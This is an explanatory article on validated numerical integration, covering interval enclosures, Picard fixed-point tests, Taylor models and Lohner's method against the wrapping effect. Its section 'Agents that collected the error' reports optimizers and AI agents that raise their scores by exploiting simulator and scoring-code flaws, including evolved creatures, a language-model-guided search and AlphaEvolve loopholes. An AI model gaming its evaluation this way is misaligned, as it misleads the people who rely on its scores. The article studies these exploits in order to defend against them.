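# Validated numerical integration: rigorous bounds on continuous-time trajectories and their use against simulator errors

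## What goes wrong when a simulator steps through time, and what is an enclosure?

Validated numerical integration is a family of computer methods for solving differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over time. An ordinary solver returns numbers that are usually very close to the true solution, but without proof of how close. A validated solver returns a set that is guaranteed to contain the true solution. The mathematician Ramon Moore laid the groundwork for these methods in the 1960s. Mathematicians now use them to prove theorems about chaotic systems, and engineers use them to check that a machine under automatic control cannot reach a dangerous state. They are also relevant to machine learning, where a program that searches for high scores in a simulator sometimes gets them by exploiting the simulator's errors.

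### How a solver steps

An initial value problem consists of a differential equation, y' = f(y), and a starting state y(0) = y₀. Here y may be one number or a long list of them, such as all the positions and velocities in a robot, and y' is its rate of change. For most equations of practical interest nobody can write the solution down as a formula, so a solver advances in short steps of length h. The simplest rule, explicit Euler, reads the rate of change at the current state and holds it constant for the whole step:

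yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h·f(yₙ)

The rate actually changes during the step. Truncation error is the error from replacing continuous motion with a finite step formula like this one. For Euler, Taylor's theorem puts its size over one step at h²/2 times the second derivative of the solution at some instant within the step. More elaborate rules, such as the Runge–Kutta family, sample f at several points and combine the samples. In general, a method of order p makes an error proportional to h^(p+1) in a single step (Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2020, *Validated simulation of ODEs*). A smaller h means more steps, so the accumulated error over a fixed span of time normally shrinks in proportion to h^p. Euler has order 1 and the classical Runge–Kutta rule has order 4.

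Truncation error can be large in widely used software. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) examined Acrobot, a two-link pendulum in the Gymnasium library of standard test environments. By default, Acrobot uses a fourth-order Runge–Kutta rule with a step of 0.2. At that step the energy, which should stay constant when no motor acts, drifts by a relative 3.55 × 10⁻³, compared with 4.19 × 10⁻⁶ at a step of 0.05. The drift at the default step violates energy conservation more than a 30% error in one of the pendulum's physical constants would.

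Rounding error arises because a computer normally stores about 16 significant digits and rounds the result of every operation to fit. A single rounding is harmless in most systems, but a chaotic system amplifies it. On another benchmark, a double pendulum balanced on a cart, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael started different releases of the simulator from identical states, with the physics unchanged. After one step the releases differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The gap then grew tenfold every 32 steps until the trajectories were clearly different.

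Many solvers let the user set an error tolerance, say 10⁻⁶, but this number does not bound the error. Typically the solver computes each step with two formulas of different order, takes the difference between the results as an estimate of the error, and shortens the step if the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Both formulas evaluate f at only a few sample points. If a brief force acts entirely between those points, both formulas miss it, and their results can agree exactly, making the estimated error zero. Even a good estimate covers only a single step, while the user cares about the error after thousands of steps, and the equation itself may magnify early errors.

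Nickel (1983), in *Using Interval Methods for the Numerical Solution of ODE's*, gives an example of a simulation that fails without chaos. The equation u' = |1 − u²| with u(0) = 0 has the solution tanh t, which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Nickel ran a Runge–Kutta method with steps of 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.0. In three of the four runs the computed value passed 1, where the equation drives it upwards, and then grew towards infinity. The failures did not follow the order of step size. These steps are coarse, and a practitioner would try finer ones, but Nickel also objects that when several approximations disagree, adding another does not tell the user where the solution is.

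### An oscillator that gains energy

A weight on a spring makes the error easy to follow. In units where the mass and the stiffness are both 1, the position x and the velocity v obey

x' = v, v' = −x.

Released from x = 1 at rest, the weight swings between 1 and −1 for ever, and its energy (x² + v²)/2 stays constant. Explicit Euler replaces this motion with

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h·vₙ, vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h·xₙ.

Square both lines and add them. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

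xₙ₊₁² + vₙ₊₁² = (1 + h²)(xₙ² + vₙ²).

With h = 0.1, every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1.01, whatever the state. After 100 steps the energy is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 times the true value, and the amplitude, which is proportional to the square root of the energy, is 1.64 instead of 1. The errors never average out because the true state moves around a circle in the plane of x and v, while each Euler step follows a tangent, which always leads outside the circle.

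Shorter steps shrink the gain without removing it. After 10 units of time, a little over one and a half swings, the figures are:

| Step h | Number of steps | Energy relative to the true value | Amplitude (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.70 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.005 |

Suppose an optimizer adjusts a mechanism inside this simulator and is rewarded for amplitude. It gains the extra 0.64 without a motor or fuel. If it can also change the spring, it can gain far more. For a spring that oscillates ω times as fast, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)². At ω = 3 and h = 0.1 that factor is 1.09, and 100 steps multiply the energy by about 5,500. The optimizer is therefore rewarded for fast motion, and a step size tested on slow motion doesn't prevent this. The direction of the error also depends on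 the formula. Implicit Euler, which uses the rate at the end of the step, divides the original oscillator's energy by 1.01 at each step, so it would reduce the optimizer's reward.

Explicit Euler is still in use. *DreamSAC* (2026) describes a learned model of physical motion that is trained with explicit Euler steps because they give stable gradients. After training, the model switches to a rule that respects energy conservation. The stated justification is that the two rules nearly agree when the step is small.

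A policy, or controller, is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses control inputs based on observed states. A world model is the mathematical model of the environment used to check a policy. In machine learning the phrase often means a learned neural network, but it also covers differential equations written by hand. A discretization exploit is behaviour that scores well in a simulator only because of the simulator's time-stepping error.

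### Agents that collected the error

The classic case comes from Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in the early 1990s, breeding from those that swam, walked or jumped best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts of such experiments, reports that Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which was adequate for ordinary movement. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The integration errors accumulated, and the creatures moved through the water at unrealistic speeds on what the account calls "free energy". The oscillator with ω = 3 suggests why twitching worked. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still links to a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat. The simulator behind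 the published creatures used a Runge–Kutta method that adapts its step to an error estimate.

In a later experiment, the optimizer could affect the step size. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. Lehman and colleagues recount that the resulting time step was so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground between one step and the next before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed them out again, adding energy each time, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, added damping at ground contact and changed the step-size rule.

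Neither account gives a measured error or mentions an automatic alarm. In both, the exploit stands out because the motion looks wrong, but one that added only 5% more speed might have looked normal. Scores can also raise suspicion. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, then turned to the simulator. The evolved controllers were producing forces so large that the stored number overflowed and came out as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing in the scoring. The error came from computer arithmetic, not the step formula, but the optimizer exploited it in the same way.

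The closest recent case involves light instead of motion. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model write programs that generate solar-panel structures, and scored each structure by simulating the sunlight it would catch in a day. High scores came from stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The ray tracer, which follows light in discrete steps, failed to register such panels as solid, so light passed through them and several panels could collect the same light. A coding agent and a human expert found the error by inspecting the winning designs for violations of physical law. They then patched the simulator and restarted the search.

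*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in pure mathematics. The paper's system, AlphaEvolve, evolves programs that construct mathematical objects. It sometimes found loopholes where the scoring code had replaced a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, with a discrete version. A function can be positive at every grid point and still be negative in between, much as Cheney's robots passed into the floor between two instants.

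Not every simulator failure is of this kind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells how agents trained to play hide-and-seek pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle until the ramps went through the wall. The agents were exploiting the simulator's contact physics, and it is unclear from the account how much a shorter time step would have helped. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), the model itself was wrong, so integrating it more accurately would not have helped. Neural networks trained on recordings of flawless walking predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics simulator.

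Numerical error can also lower a policy's score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports robot benchmarks in which the policy sets an object down correctly, the contact solver flings it away, and the benchmark records a failure. The accompanying tool replays an episode exactly, then reruns it with one solver parameter changed, which is a good way to expose such an artefact. A similar comparison in *PhySA* (2026) changed only the integration step in a simulation of a walking humanoid and kept the policy's decision rate fixed. With the coarser step, spikes from foot contacts dominated the measure of smoothness, so a reward based on that measure would have depended partly on the step size.

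### Sets instead of points

Rerunning with a shorter step is good practice, but it compares one approximation with another. An enclosure is a computed set proved to contain the true solution, or all true solutions from a set of starting states. In Alexandre dit Sandretto's notation, an ordinary solver returns values yᵢ ≈ y(tᵢ), while a validated solver returns sets [yᵢ] such that y(tᵢ) ∈ [yᵢ].

Unlike approximations, enclosures of the same solution can be intersected, and each one added either tightens the bounds or leaves them unchanged. For the equation whose Runge–Kutta solution blew up, Nickel took a crude enclosure from theory, the interval from 1 − e⁻ᵗ to 1, which is tight at late times. An enclosure computed with a coarse step of 0.5 was tight at early times and loose later. Both contain the solution, so their overlap does too, and it is far better than either alone.

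The reachable set is the set of all states a system can be in at a given time, or over a time span, given its starting states and inputs. A flowpipe is a chain of enclosures, one per time step, that covers the reachable set at every instant of the span, including the instants between steps when Cheney's robots sank into the floor. A method is sound if it never excludes a behaviour that the equations allow. If a sound flowpipe stays clear of an obstacle, so does the system. Conservatism is the excess of an enclosure over the reachable set. Because of it, a flowpipe may touch an obstacle that no real trajectory touches, and the method then can't prove that a safe system is safe. A checker that judges a policy by the worst state in the flowpipe does not reward it for energy that the equations do not supply, but it is harder to say how far this protects a whole world model.

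The basic tool is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of numbers:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

For example, [−1, 2] · [3, 4] = [−4, 8]. To handle rounding error, the computer rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. This outward rounding can make an interval slightly too wide but never too narrow. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, so it becomes a tiny interval between two neighbouring machine numbers.

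Interval arithmetic can overestimate a range when a variable occurs more than once in an expression. Subtraction follows the rule [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. For x in [0, 1], the expression x − x is always 0, but the rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent quantities with the same range. This dependency problem is a main source of bounds that are wider than necessary. Rewriting the expression can help. On [0, 1], x(1 − x) evaluates to [0, 1], while the equivalent ¼ − (x − ½)² gives the exact range [0, ¼], provided the computer squares the bracket as a single operation. Splitting the range can also help, since x − x gives only [−½, ½] on each half of [0, 1]. Over many time steps, these overestimates can compound and widen the bounds.

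Interval arithmetic applied to Euler's rule encloses only the number that the formula produces, including the error that adds spurious energy to the oscillator. A validated method must also bound this truncation error, and Taylor's theorem gives an expression for it. Starting from x = 1 and v = 0, the position at any time t up to 0.1 equals 1 + (t²/2)·x''(s) for some s between 0 and t. Since x'' = −x and conservation of energy keeps x between −1 and 1, the position stays within 1 ± 0.005 for the whole step. The true value at t = 0.1, cos 0.1 ≈ 0.995004, is just inside this interval. The interval also contains 1.003, so a check against an obstacle there could not rule out a collision, even though the weight never reaches that position.

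This calculation used conservation of energy to bound x without solving the equation, but most equations have no such law.

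## How can a computer prove a bound on a solution it cannot write down?

Where no conservation law helps, a solver can guess a bound and then check the guess. The check begins by rewriting the differential equation x' = f(x), with x(0) = x₀, as an integral equation:

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

The unknown x appears on both sides of this equation, so the equation does not yet give x. But the right-hand side is defined for any continuous function u, whether or not u is a solution. It is the starting state plus the integral of f(u(s)), the rate of change at each point along u. The Picard operator P maps u to the resulting function, Pu. A function solves the differential equation from that starting state exactly when it is a fixed point of P, meaning that P returns it unchanged.

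### Testing a guess

The guess is a whole set of functions. In the simplest version, the solver picks a box R and considers every continuous function whose values stay in R from time 0 to time h. Along any such function the rate of change lies in f(R), so Pu cannot leave x₀ + [0, h]·f(R). The solver therefore tests whether

x₀ + [0, h]·f(R) ⊆ R.

If this holds, P maps the set into itself, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the set contains a fixed point. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] must meet the diagonal, where its output equals its input. Schauder's theorem extends this result to suitable sets of functions. Alexandre dit Sandretto instead uses Banach's theorem, which also requires P to bring functions closer together and shows that the fixed point is unique. If f is smooth, each starting state has only one solution anyway, so the fixed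 point is the true solution.

Take the oscillator again, with x = 1, v = 0 and h = 0.1. Guess that x stays in [0.98, 1] and v in [−0.11, 0]. Since x' = v and v' = −x, the test gives

x ∈ 1 + [0, 0.1]·[−0.11, 0] = [0.989, 1],

v ∈ 0 + [0, 0.1]·[−1, −0.98] = [−0.1, 0].

Both intervals lie inside the guess, so the true motion stays within them for the whole step. A short enough step always passes this test. If the box extends a distance r around the starting state and the speed inside it is at most M, no solution can leave it before time r/M. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2025) uses this condition in its review of the classical existence theorem.

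The test also proves that a solution exists over the whole step, which is not obvious in advance. For example, the equation x' = x² with x(0) = z > 0 has the solution z/(1 − zt), which becomes infinite at t = 1/z. With z = 1 and h = 0.1, explicit Euler returns about 6.1 at t = 1 and 9.9 at t = 1.1, even though the solution doesn't exist at either time. A Picard test can't pass on a step that contains the blow-up, because passing implies a bounded solution throughout the step.

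*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) shows that a more elementary argument can replace Schauder's theorem when the image lies strictly inside the guess. The solution starts inside the guess, and for as long as it has stayed inside, the test guarantees that it is some distance from the edge. It would have to reach the edge before it could leave, so it never leaves.

### One step of x' = x², in full

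A fixed box is a crude guess for where a moving solution lies. Qian and Platzer work through a better guess for x' = x², with starting states z in [1, 5/4] and a time step of 1/8. They guess that the solution is Euler's formula, z + z²t, plus an error e(t) between −1/8 and 1/8. A polynomial paired with an error interval is called a Taylor model.

Write r for z + z²t. Over the step, r lies between 1 and 3/2. The equation squares the state, and the square of the guess is r² + 2re + e². Interval arithmetic puts 2re in [−3/8, 3/8] and e² in [0, 1/64], so the rate of change differs from r² by an amount in [−3/8, 25/64]. The polynomial part can be integrated exactly:

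z + ∫₀ᵗ (z + z²s)² ds = z + z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3

The first two terms on the right are the guessed polynomial. What the Picard operator returns therefore differs from that polynomial by

z³t² + z⁴t³/3 + t·[−3/8, 25/64].

The lowest possible value is −3/64, because the two polynomial terms are never negative and t is at most 1/8. The highest occurs at z = 5/4 and t = 1/8, where the three parts are about 0.0305, 0.0016 and 0.0488, for a total of about 0.0809. Qian and Platzer give the slightly larger bound 21/256 ≈ 0.0820. The image [−3/64, 21/256] lies inside [−1/8, 1/8], so the test passes.

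This equation has a known solution, so the result is easy to check. The true error of the guessed polynomial is

z/(1 − zt) − (z + z²t) = z³t²/(1 − zt),

which runs from 0 to about 0.0362 over the same starting states and times. The proved interval contains this range and is about 3.6 times as wide. Since the true solution equals its own Picard image, the solver may apply the operator again to the smaller interval, which narrows it to about [−0.018, 0.064].

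The test can fail even when the guess is correct. An error interval of ±0.04 would be a correct guess, since the true error never exceeds 0.0362, but the same calculation gives an image that reaches 0.047, so the test fails. The solver then has to widen the guess or shorten the step.

The guess needs no justification, so it can come from an ordinary solver. Van der Hoeven (2025), in *Certifying trajectories of dynamical systems*, recommends computing the whole trajectory numerically first and certifying it afterwards. Separate pieces can then be certified in parallel, although the numerical integration is essentially sequential.

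### From a rough enclosure to a tight one

The interval approach goes back to Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. According to Zhang and Yap, apparently all validated solvers since then have alternated between two phases. The first finds a rough enclosure F that holds over the whole step, usually with a Picard test. The second uses F to compute a much tighter enclosure at the end of the step. *Validated solutions of initial value problems for ordinary differential equations* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Corliss, 1999) surveys three techniques for the rough enclosure and five for the tight one.

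The interval Taylor method obtains the tight enclosure from a Taylor series in time. Let cᵢ(x) be the coefficient of tⁱ in the solution that starts at x. Then c₀(x) = x and c₁(x) = f(x), and the later coefficients follow from the equation itself:

cᵢ(x) = (1/i)·cᵢ₋₁'(x)·f(x)

In several dimensions, cᵢ₋₁' is the matrix of partial derivatives. Taylor's theorem with k terms gives

x(h) ∈ c₀(x₀) + h·c₁(x₀) + … + hᵏ⁻¹·cₖ₋₁(x₀) + hᵏ·cₖ(F).

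The last term bounds the truncation error, which depends on the state at some unknown time within the step. Because F contains the state throughout the step, the solver evaluates the coefficient over all of F. A loose F widens the bound only slightly, because the coefficient is multiplied by the small factor hᵏ.

Automatic differentiation computes Taylor coefficients directly, without writing out high derivatives as formulas, which would be enormous. For x' = x², suppose x = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … The coefficient of tⁱ in x² is a₀aᵢ + a₁aᵢ₋₁ + … + aᵢa₀, and the coefficient of tⁱ in x' is (i + 1)·aᵢ₊₁. Setting them equal gives each new coefficient from the earlier ones by multiplication and addition. Sums, quotients, sines and exponentials have similar rules, and all of these rules work on intervals as well as numbers.

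For x' = x² the recurrence gives cᵢ(x) = xⁱ⁺¹. Start at x = 1 with h = 1/8. The box [1, 1.2] passes the Picard test, since 1 + [0, 1/8]·[1, 1.44] = [1, 1.18], so F = [1, 1.18]. With four terms, the formula gives

1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + (1/4096)·[1, 1.18⁵] ≈ [1.14282, 1.14314].

The true value is 8/7 ≈ 1.142857. The same rough enclosure, of width 0.18, gives these widths at the end of the step:

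| Number of terms k | Width of the enclosure at t = 1/8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.00031 |
| 8 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Zhang and Yap use 20 terms in most of their experiments. With 20 terms, the truncation error for this step is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

A set of starting states needs more care. For x' = −x, solutions approach each other, and two Taylor terms give x − hx. With x in [1, 2] and h = 0.1, interval arithmetic returns [1, 2] − [0.1, 0.2] = [0.8, 1.9], which is wider than the starting interval. This is the dependency problem again. The usual remedy follows the midpoint m of the starting box E and bounds separately how far other starting states can end up from it:

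x(h) ∈ Σ hⁱ·cᵢ(m) + (Σ hⁱ·cᵢ'(E))·(E − m) + hᵏ·cₖ(F), with both sums running from i = 0 to k − 1

In the example, the first two parts are now 1.35 + 0.9·[−0.5, 0.5] = [0.9, 1.8], which shrinks as it should.

### How long a step can be

In the scheme that Alexandre dit Sandretto describes, the solver applies the Picard operator to a candidate box a limited number of times. If the image still isn't inside the candidate, the solver halves the step size h and starts again. It also halves h if the bound on the truncation error exceeds the user's tolerance. After a success it multiplies h by (tolerance/error bound)^(1/p) for a method of order p, because otherwise steps could only get shorter. Ordinary solvers use a similar rule, but here the error in the formula is a proved bound for the step.

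Zhang and Yap search for a long step more directly. They set a limit on the remainder and guess a time span. They then bound the kth coefficient over the region the solution might cross in that span, and calculate the longest step that keeps the remainder within the limit. If this step is shorter than the guess, they halve the guess and repeat. A shorter guess gives a smaller region and a smaller bound on the coefficient, so the provable step gets longer. In 32 single-step tests, the repetition lengthened the step by factors from 38 to more than 10¹⁴. The largest factors came from an initial guess of 10 time units, which was far too long for these systems.

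Near a blow-up, every such rule shrinks the step towards zero. For x' = x² from a single state z, a box [z, R] passes the simple Picard test for a step of length h only if z + hR² ≤ R. Such an R exists only when h ≤ 1/(4z), a quarter of the time left before the solution becomes infinite. Even if the enclosure at the end of each step is exact, at least (3/4)ⁿ of the original time remains after n steps, so the solver never reaches the blow-up time.

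A higher-order test that replaces the single term f(R) with Taylor terms allows longer steps. For this equation, a step can cover about 45% of the remaining time with 20 terms, and never more than half with any number of terms. Van der Hoeven's "Lagrange models", which track the remainder more finely, work for any step shorter than the Taylor series' radius of convergence, given enough terms and digits. That radius depends on singularities at both real and complex times. Nickel's solution tanh t is smooth at every real time but becomes infinite at t = ±iπ/2, so its series around 0 converges only up to about 1.57.

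A solver's step size can shrink towards zero even when the solution does not blow up. In *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, Zhang and Yap (2026) ran two established solvers, VNODE-LP and CAPD, on a predator–prey model with periodic solutions. By time 5.5, VNODE-LP had stopped because its step had fallen below a threshold, and CAPD had stopped without output. The enclosures had become too wide for the solvers to continue.

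### Runge–Kutta steps with a proved error

The tight phase can use a Runge–Kutta formula instead of a Taylor series. In *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*, Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot (2016) evaluate an ordinary Runge–Kutta formula in interval arithmetic and add a proved bound on its truncation error. For a method of order p, the Taylor series of the numerical and exact solutions agree up to the term in hᵖ, so the error is the difference between the two remainders. John Butcher's theory of Runge–Kutta methods expresses this difference through derivatives of f, which the solver evaluates on the rough enclosure to bound the error.

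Heun's method, of order 2, averages the rates at the start of a step and at the end of an Euler step. For x' = x² from 1 with h = 1/8, it returns 1.14160, slightly below the true value of 8/7. The difference of the remainders lies in (1/512)·([1, 1.18⁴] − 1/2). Adding this interval to Heun's result gives about [1.14257, 1.14442], which contains 8/7.

Implicit Runge–Kutta methods are attractive because they remain stable on equations that mix very fast and very slow changes. They are difficult to evaluate because the sampled rates appear on both sides of the formula. The rough enclosure helps with this too, since every true rate during the step lies in f(F). The solver starts from that interval, substitutes it into the formula, intersects the result with the previous interval, and repeats until the interval stops shrinking. The DynIBEX library implements these methods and can obtain the truncation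 error by symbolic or automatic differentiation. For n variables, Alexandre dit Sandretto gives the complexity of direct evaluation as order nᵖ⁺¹ and that of the automatic version as order n·(p + 1)^(5/2).

### Algorithms that are certain to finish

A solver that alternates the two phases is correct whenever it finishes, but it may never finish, or its final box may be too wide to be useful. Zhang and Yap proved that their 2025 algorithm halts with an enclosure narrower than whatever width ε the user requests. The proof assumes that a solution exists over the whole time span from every state in the starting box. Zhang and Yap know of no general way to decide whether this assumption holds, and if it doesn't, the proof does not apply.

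The algorithm may also shrink the starting box, because a large box can make the requested output width impossible. Over one unit of time, x' = x² carries [0.8, 0.9] to [4, 9], so a box containing every endpoint must be at least 5 wide. When the requested width was below 0.01, the algorithm kept only a small interval around 0.85. It doesn't need to shrink the box if the user supplies a single starting state.

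The halting proof uses the logarithmic norm μ, which bounds how fast neighbouring solutions separate. If two solutions start a distance d apart, they are at most d·e^(μt) apart at time t. μ can be negative, in which case the solutions approach each other. After each new step, the algorithm measures the latest enclosure and, if it is too wide, refines all the steps so far. It cuts them into smaller steps, lowers the permitted error δ per step, and halves the starting box. With m steps and a starting box of half-width r₀, the final half-width is at most e^μ·(r₀ + mδ), where μ here is multiplied by the length of the time span. Repeated halving drives both r₀ and δ to zero, so the width eventually falls below ε.

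The algorithm in *Covers for Initial Value Problem* splits the starting box and treats every piece, where the earlier algorithm would keep only part of the box. It returns a finite collection of boxes that covers all the end states and extends no more than ε beyond them in any coordinate. Several boxes can fit a curved set more closely than a single box can. In an example the paper takes from Eijgenraam, x' = 0 and y' = x², with x starting between −1 and 1 and y at 0. After one unit of time, the end states form the parabola y = x². Any convex set, such as a box, that contains both ends of this curve also contains the point (0, 1), although the solution with x = 0 stays at y = 0.

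The algorithm can need to split the starting box into many pieces. For a box of width w in n dimensions over a time H, the bound on the number of pieces grows like (2w·e^(μH)/ε)ⁿ. On the predator–prey model on which the two older solvers failed, the algorithm took 3.4 seconds with ε = 1, and 1.2 seconds when it covered only the boundary of the end set. Much of this advantage probably comes from splitting the starting box, which a user of the older solvers could also do by hand. The proof that any ε is attainable assumes arithmetic with unlimited digits, so it does not cover the program that Zhang and Yap timed, which uses ordinary machine arithmetic.

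One ingredient of the halting proof is the Euler tube, a guarantee that a path of Euler steps stays within δ of the true solution. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, extend it to Taylor polynomials of any degree p. Suppose that the coefficient of order p + 1 never exceeds M in size. A step of length s then adds an error of at most M·sᵖ⁺¹, while earlier errors grow by at most a factor e^(μs). Adding this up over a time h shows that, for μ > 0, the path stays within δ if

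s ≤ (μδ / (M·(e^(μh) − 1)))^(1/p).

For μ = 0 the condition becomes s ≤ (δ/(Mh))^(1/p), and steps that satisfy it keep the accumulated error within δ at every instant. The oscillator has μ = 0 because the distance between any two of its solutions stays constant. Staying within 0.01 of the true motion for 10 time units requires Euler steps of about 0.00198. With that step, Euler's amplitude after 10 units is about 1.0099 instead of 1, so the bound is almost exact here. With degree 3 the permitted step is about 0.29, so 35 steps are enough instead of roughly 5,000.

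For a ball of starting states of radius r₀, the tube also gives an enclosure of the end states, which is a ball of radius r₀·e^(μh) + δ around the end of the path. In Zhang and Yap's tests, adding tubes of degree 19 cut the time for the predator–prey model from 19.3 to 7.06 seconds, but for the Van der Pol oscillator only from 35.3 to 34.1 seconds. A higher degree was not always faster, since degree 1 took 8.05 seconds on the predator–prey model and degree 7 took 11.0. Degree 19 benefits from reusing quantities the solver has already computed for its 20-term Taylor step.

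## Why do the bounds swell over time, and how does CAPD contain them?

Even when every step is almost exact, enclosures can grow until they are useless, because a solver has to store each one in some simple shape. The oscillator shows how this happens. Its states move in circles, so a square of starting states in the plane of x and v turns around the origin without changing size. After a turn through a small angle h, the smallest upright box around a square of width w has width

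w·(cos h + sin h).

A solver that stores only upright boxes starts the next step from this larger box. The box contains states that no solution from the original square can reach, but the solver must follow them too, and then it boxes the result again. This growth is the wrapping effect, which Moore noticed in the 1960s. A full turn takes 2π/h steps, so it multiplies the width by (cos h + sin h) to the power 2π/h:

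| Angle per step h | Steps per turn | Growth in width over one turn |
|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.1 | about 63 | 297 |
| 0.01 | about 628 | 503 |
| tending to 0 | unlimited | 535 |

For small h, cos h + sin h is close to 1 + h, and as h shrinks, the product over a full turn rises toward e^(2π) ≈ 535, the factor that Nickel gives. Shorter steps, the usual way to reduce truncation error, therefore make wrapping slightly worse. After ten turns the box is about 2 × 10²⁷ times too wide, even if the solver makes no truncation or rounding error.

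Wrapping can also hide that a system settles down. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) examines a digital filter that computes each value as 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a slightly varying input. The values settle near 14. In interval arithmetic, however, widths add even when intervals are subtracted, so each new width is 1.8 times the last, plus 0.9 times the one before, plus the input's width. The widths grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step, and after 500 steps the interval is about 4 × 10¹⁷⁰ wide.

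Using a disc as the enclosure would stop the swelling for the oscillator, since a disc looks the same after any rotation, but Nickel warns that round enclosures can grow even faster on other simple linear systems. For linear equations, Nickel and Rudolf Lohner independently found a better method, which follows only the corners of the set. A linear map sends a triangle to a triangle, so the trajectories of the three corners determine where every solution starting in the triangle goes. J. Conradt tried this on the oscillator with arithmetic of about seven digits. The naive interval bounds were useless by time 52, but the corner method still bounded the error of a numerical solution to within 0.005 at time 2,152. Nonlinear equations bend the straight edges between the corners, so the corners alone no longer determine the set.

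### A box that turns with the solution

Lohner's more general remedy is to store the set as a tilted box c + A·r, where c is the centre, r is a box around zero, and the columns of the matrix A give the directions of the edges. For a linear equation, one step multiplies every state by a fixed matrix T and adds a small interval vector z for truncation and rounding errors. Without z, the new set would be exactly Tc + (TA)·r. For the rotating square, TA includes the rotation and r keeps its width.

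The difficulty is absorbing the upright box z into the tilted one. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes the parallelepiped method, which keeps TA as the new matrix and uses its inverse to express z in terms of the tilted box's edges. This works well only if T stretches all directions about equally. Otherwise the edges turn towards the direction of fastest growth until they are nearly parallel.

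Suppose T doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the starting square stands on a corner, with edge vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). After ten steps the edge vectors are about (1024, 0.001) and (1024, −0.001). To cover a vertical error of size ε, the solver must extend the box along each edge by 512ε times that edge's vector, which widens the set sideways by about a million times ε. Neher and colleagues conclude that the parallelepiped method usually breaks down.

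Lohner's QR method makes the edges perpendicular again at every step. A QR factorization writes a matrix as a product Q·R, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R has only zeros below its diagonal. One step goes as follows:

1. Move the centre to Tc + m, where m is the midpoint of z.
2. Compute TA and sort its columns so that the longest edge of the set comes first.
3. Factor the result into Q·R. The first column of Q points along the longest edge, and each later column points along whatever part of the next edge is perpendicular to the columns already found.
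4. Take Q as the new matrix and (QᵀTA)·r + Qᵀ(z − m) as the new box.

Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, is also its inverse, so the last line expresses the old set and the new error in the new axes. In two dimensions, an error of size ε now widens the box by at most √2·ε in each direction, instead of a million ε. However, the box includes some excess at every step where the edges of TA are not already perpendicular. For a nonlinear equation, the matrix of partial derivatives replaces T. The derivatives vary across the set, so the matrix entries are intervals, whose widths add to the error.

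Revol quotes a bound by Nedialkov and Jackson on how far the starting set can spread when the matrix T is fixed. Apart from a constant factor, this bound grows no faster than the true solutions. The constant is large when the eigenvectors of T, the directions that T only stretches or shrinks, are far from perpendicular.

Revol's experiments were less encouraging than this bound. On random systems with 10 and 100 variables, all of which settle down in exact arithmetic, the bounds from Lohner's method diverged after roughly 30 to 50 steps. The tests used a basic QR factorization without the column sorting that Lohner recommends, which may have worsened the results. Lohner's method did best on ill-conditioned matrices, and plain boxes did best on well-conditioned, well-scaled ones, so Revol suggests running both in parallel. Affine arithmetic, which tracks errors shared between variables, kept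 the 10-variable bounds from diverging but took about 500 times as long as Lohner's method.

According to Zhang and Yap, experts regard Lohner's method as the best defence against wrapping, although nobody has studied the complexity of its repeated factorizations. Zhang and Yap left the method out of their own algorithm to see how far other techniques could go. Van der Hoeven's alternative is to change the order of the calculation by multiplying the matrices of neighbouring steps in pairs, then multiplying those products in pairs, and so on. With 1,000 steps, each matrix goes through about ten rounds of multiplication instead of up to a thousand. For powers of a single rotation matrix, the relative error then grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

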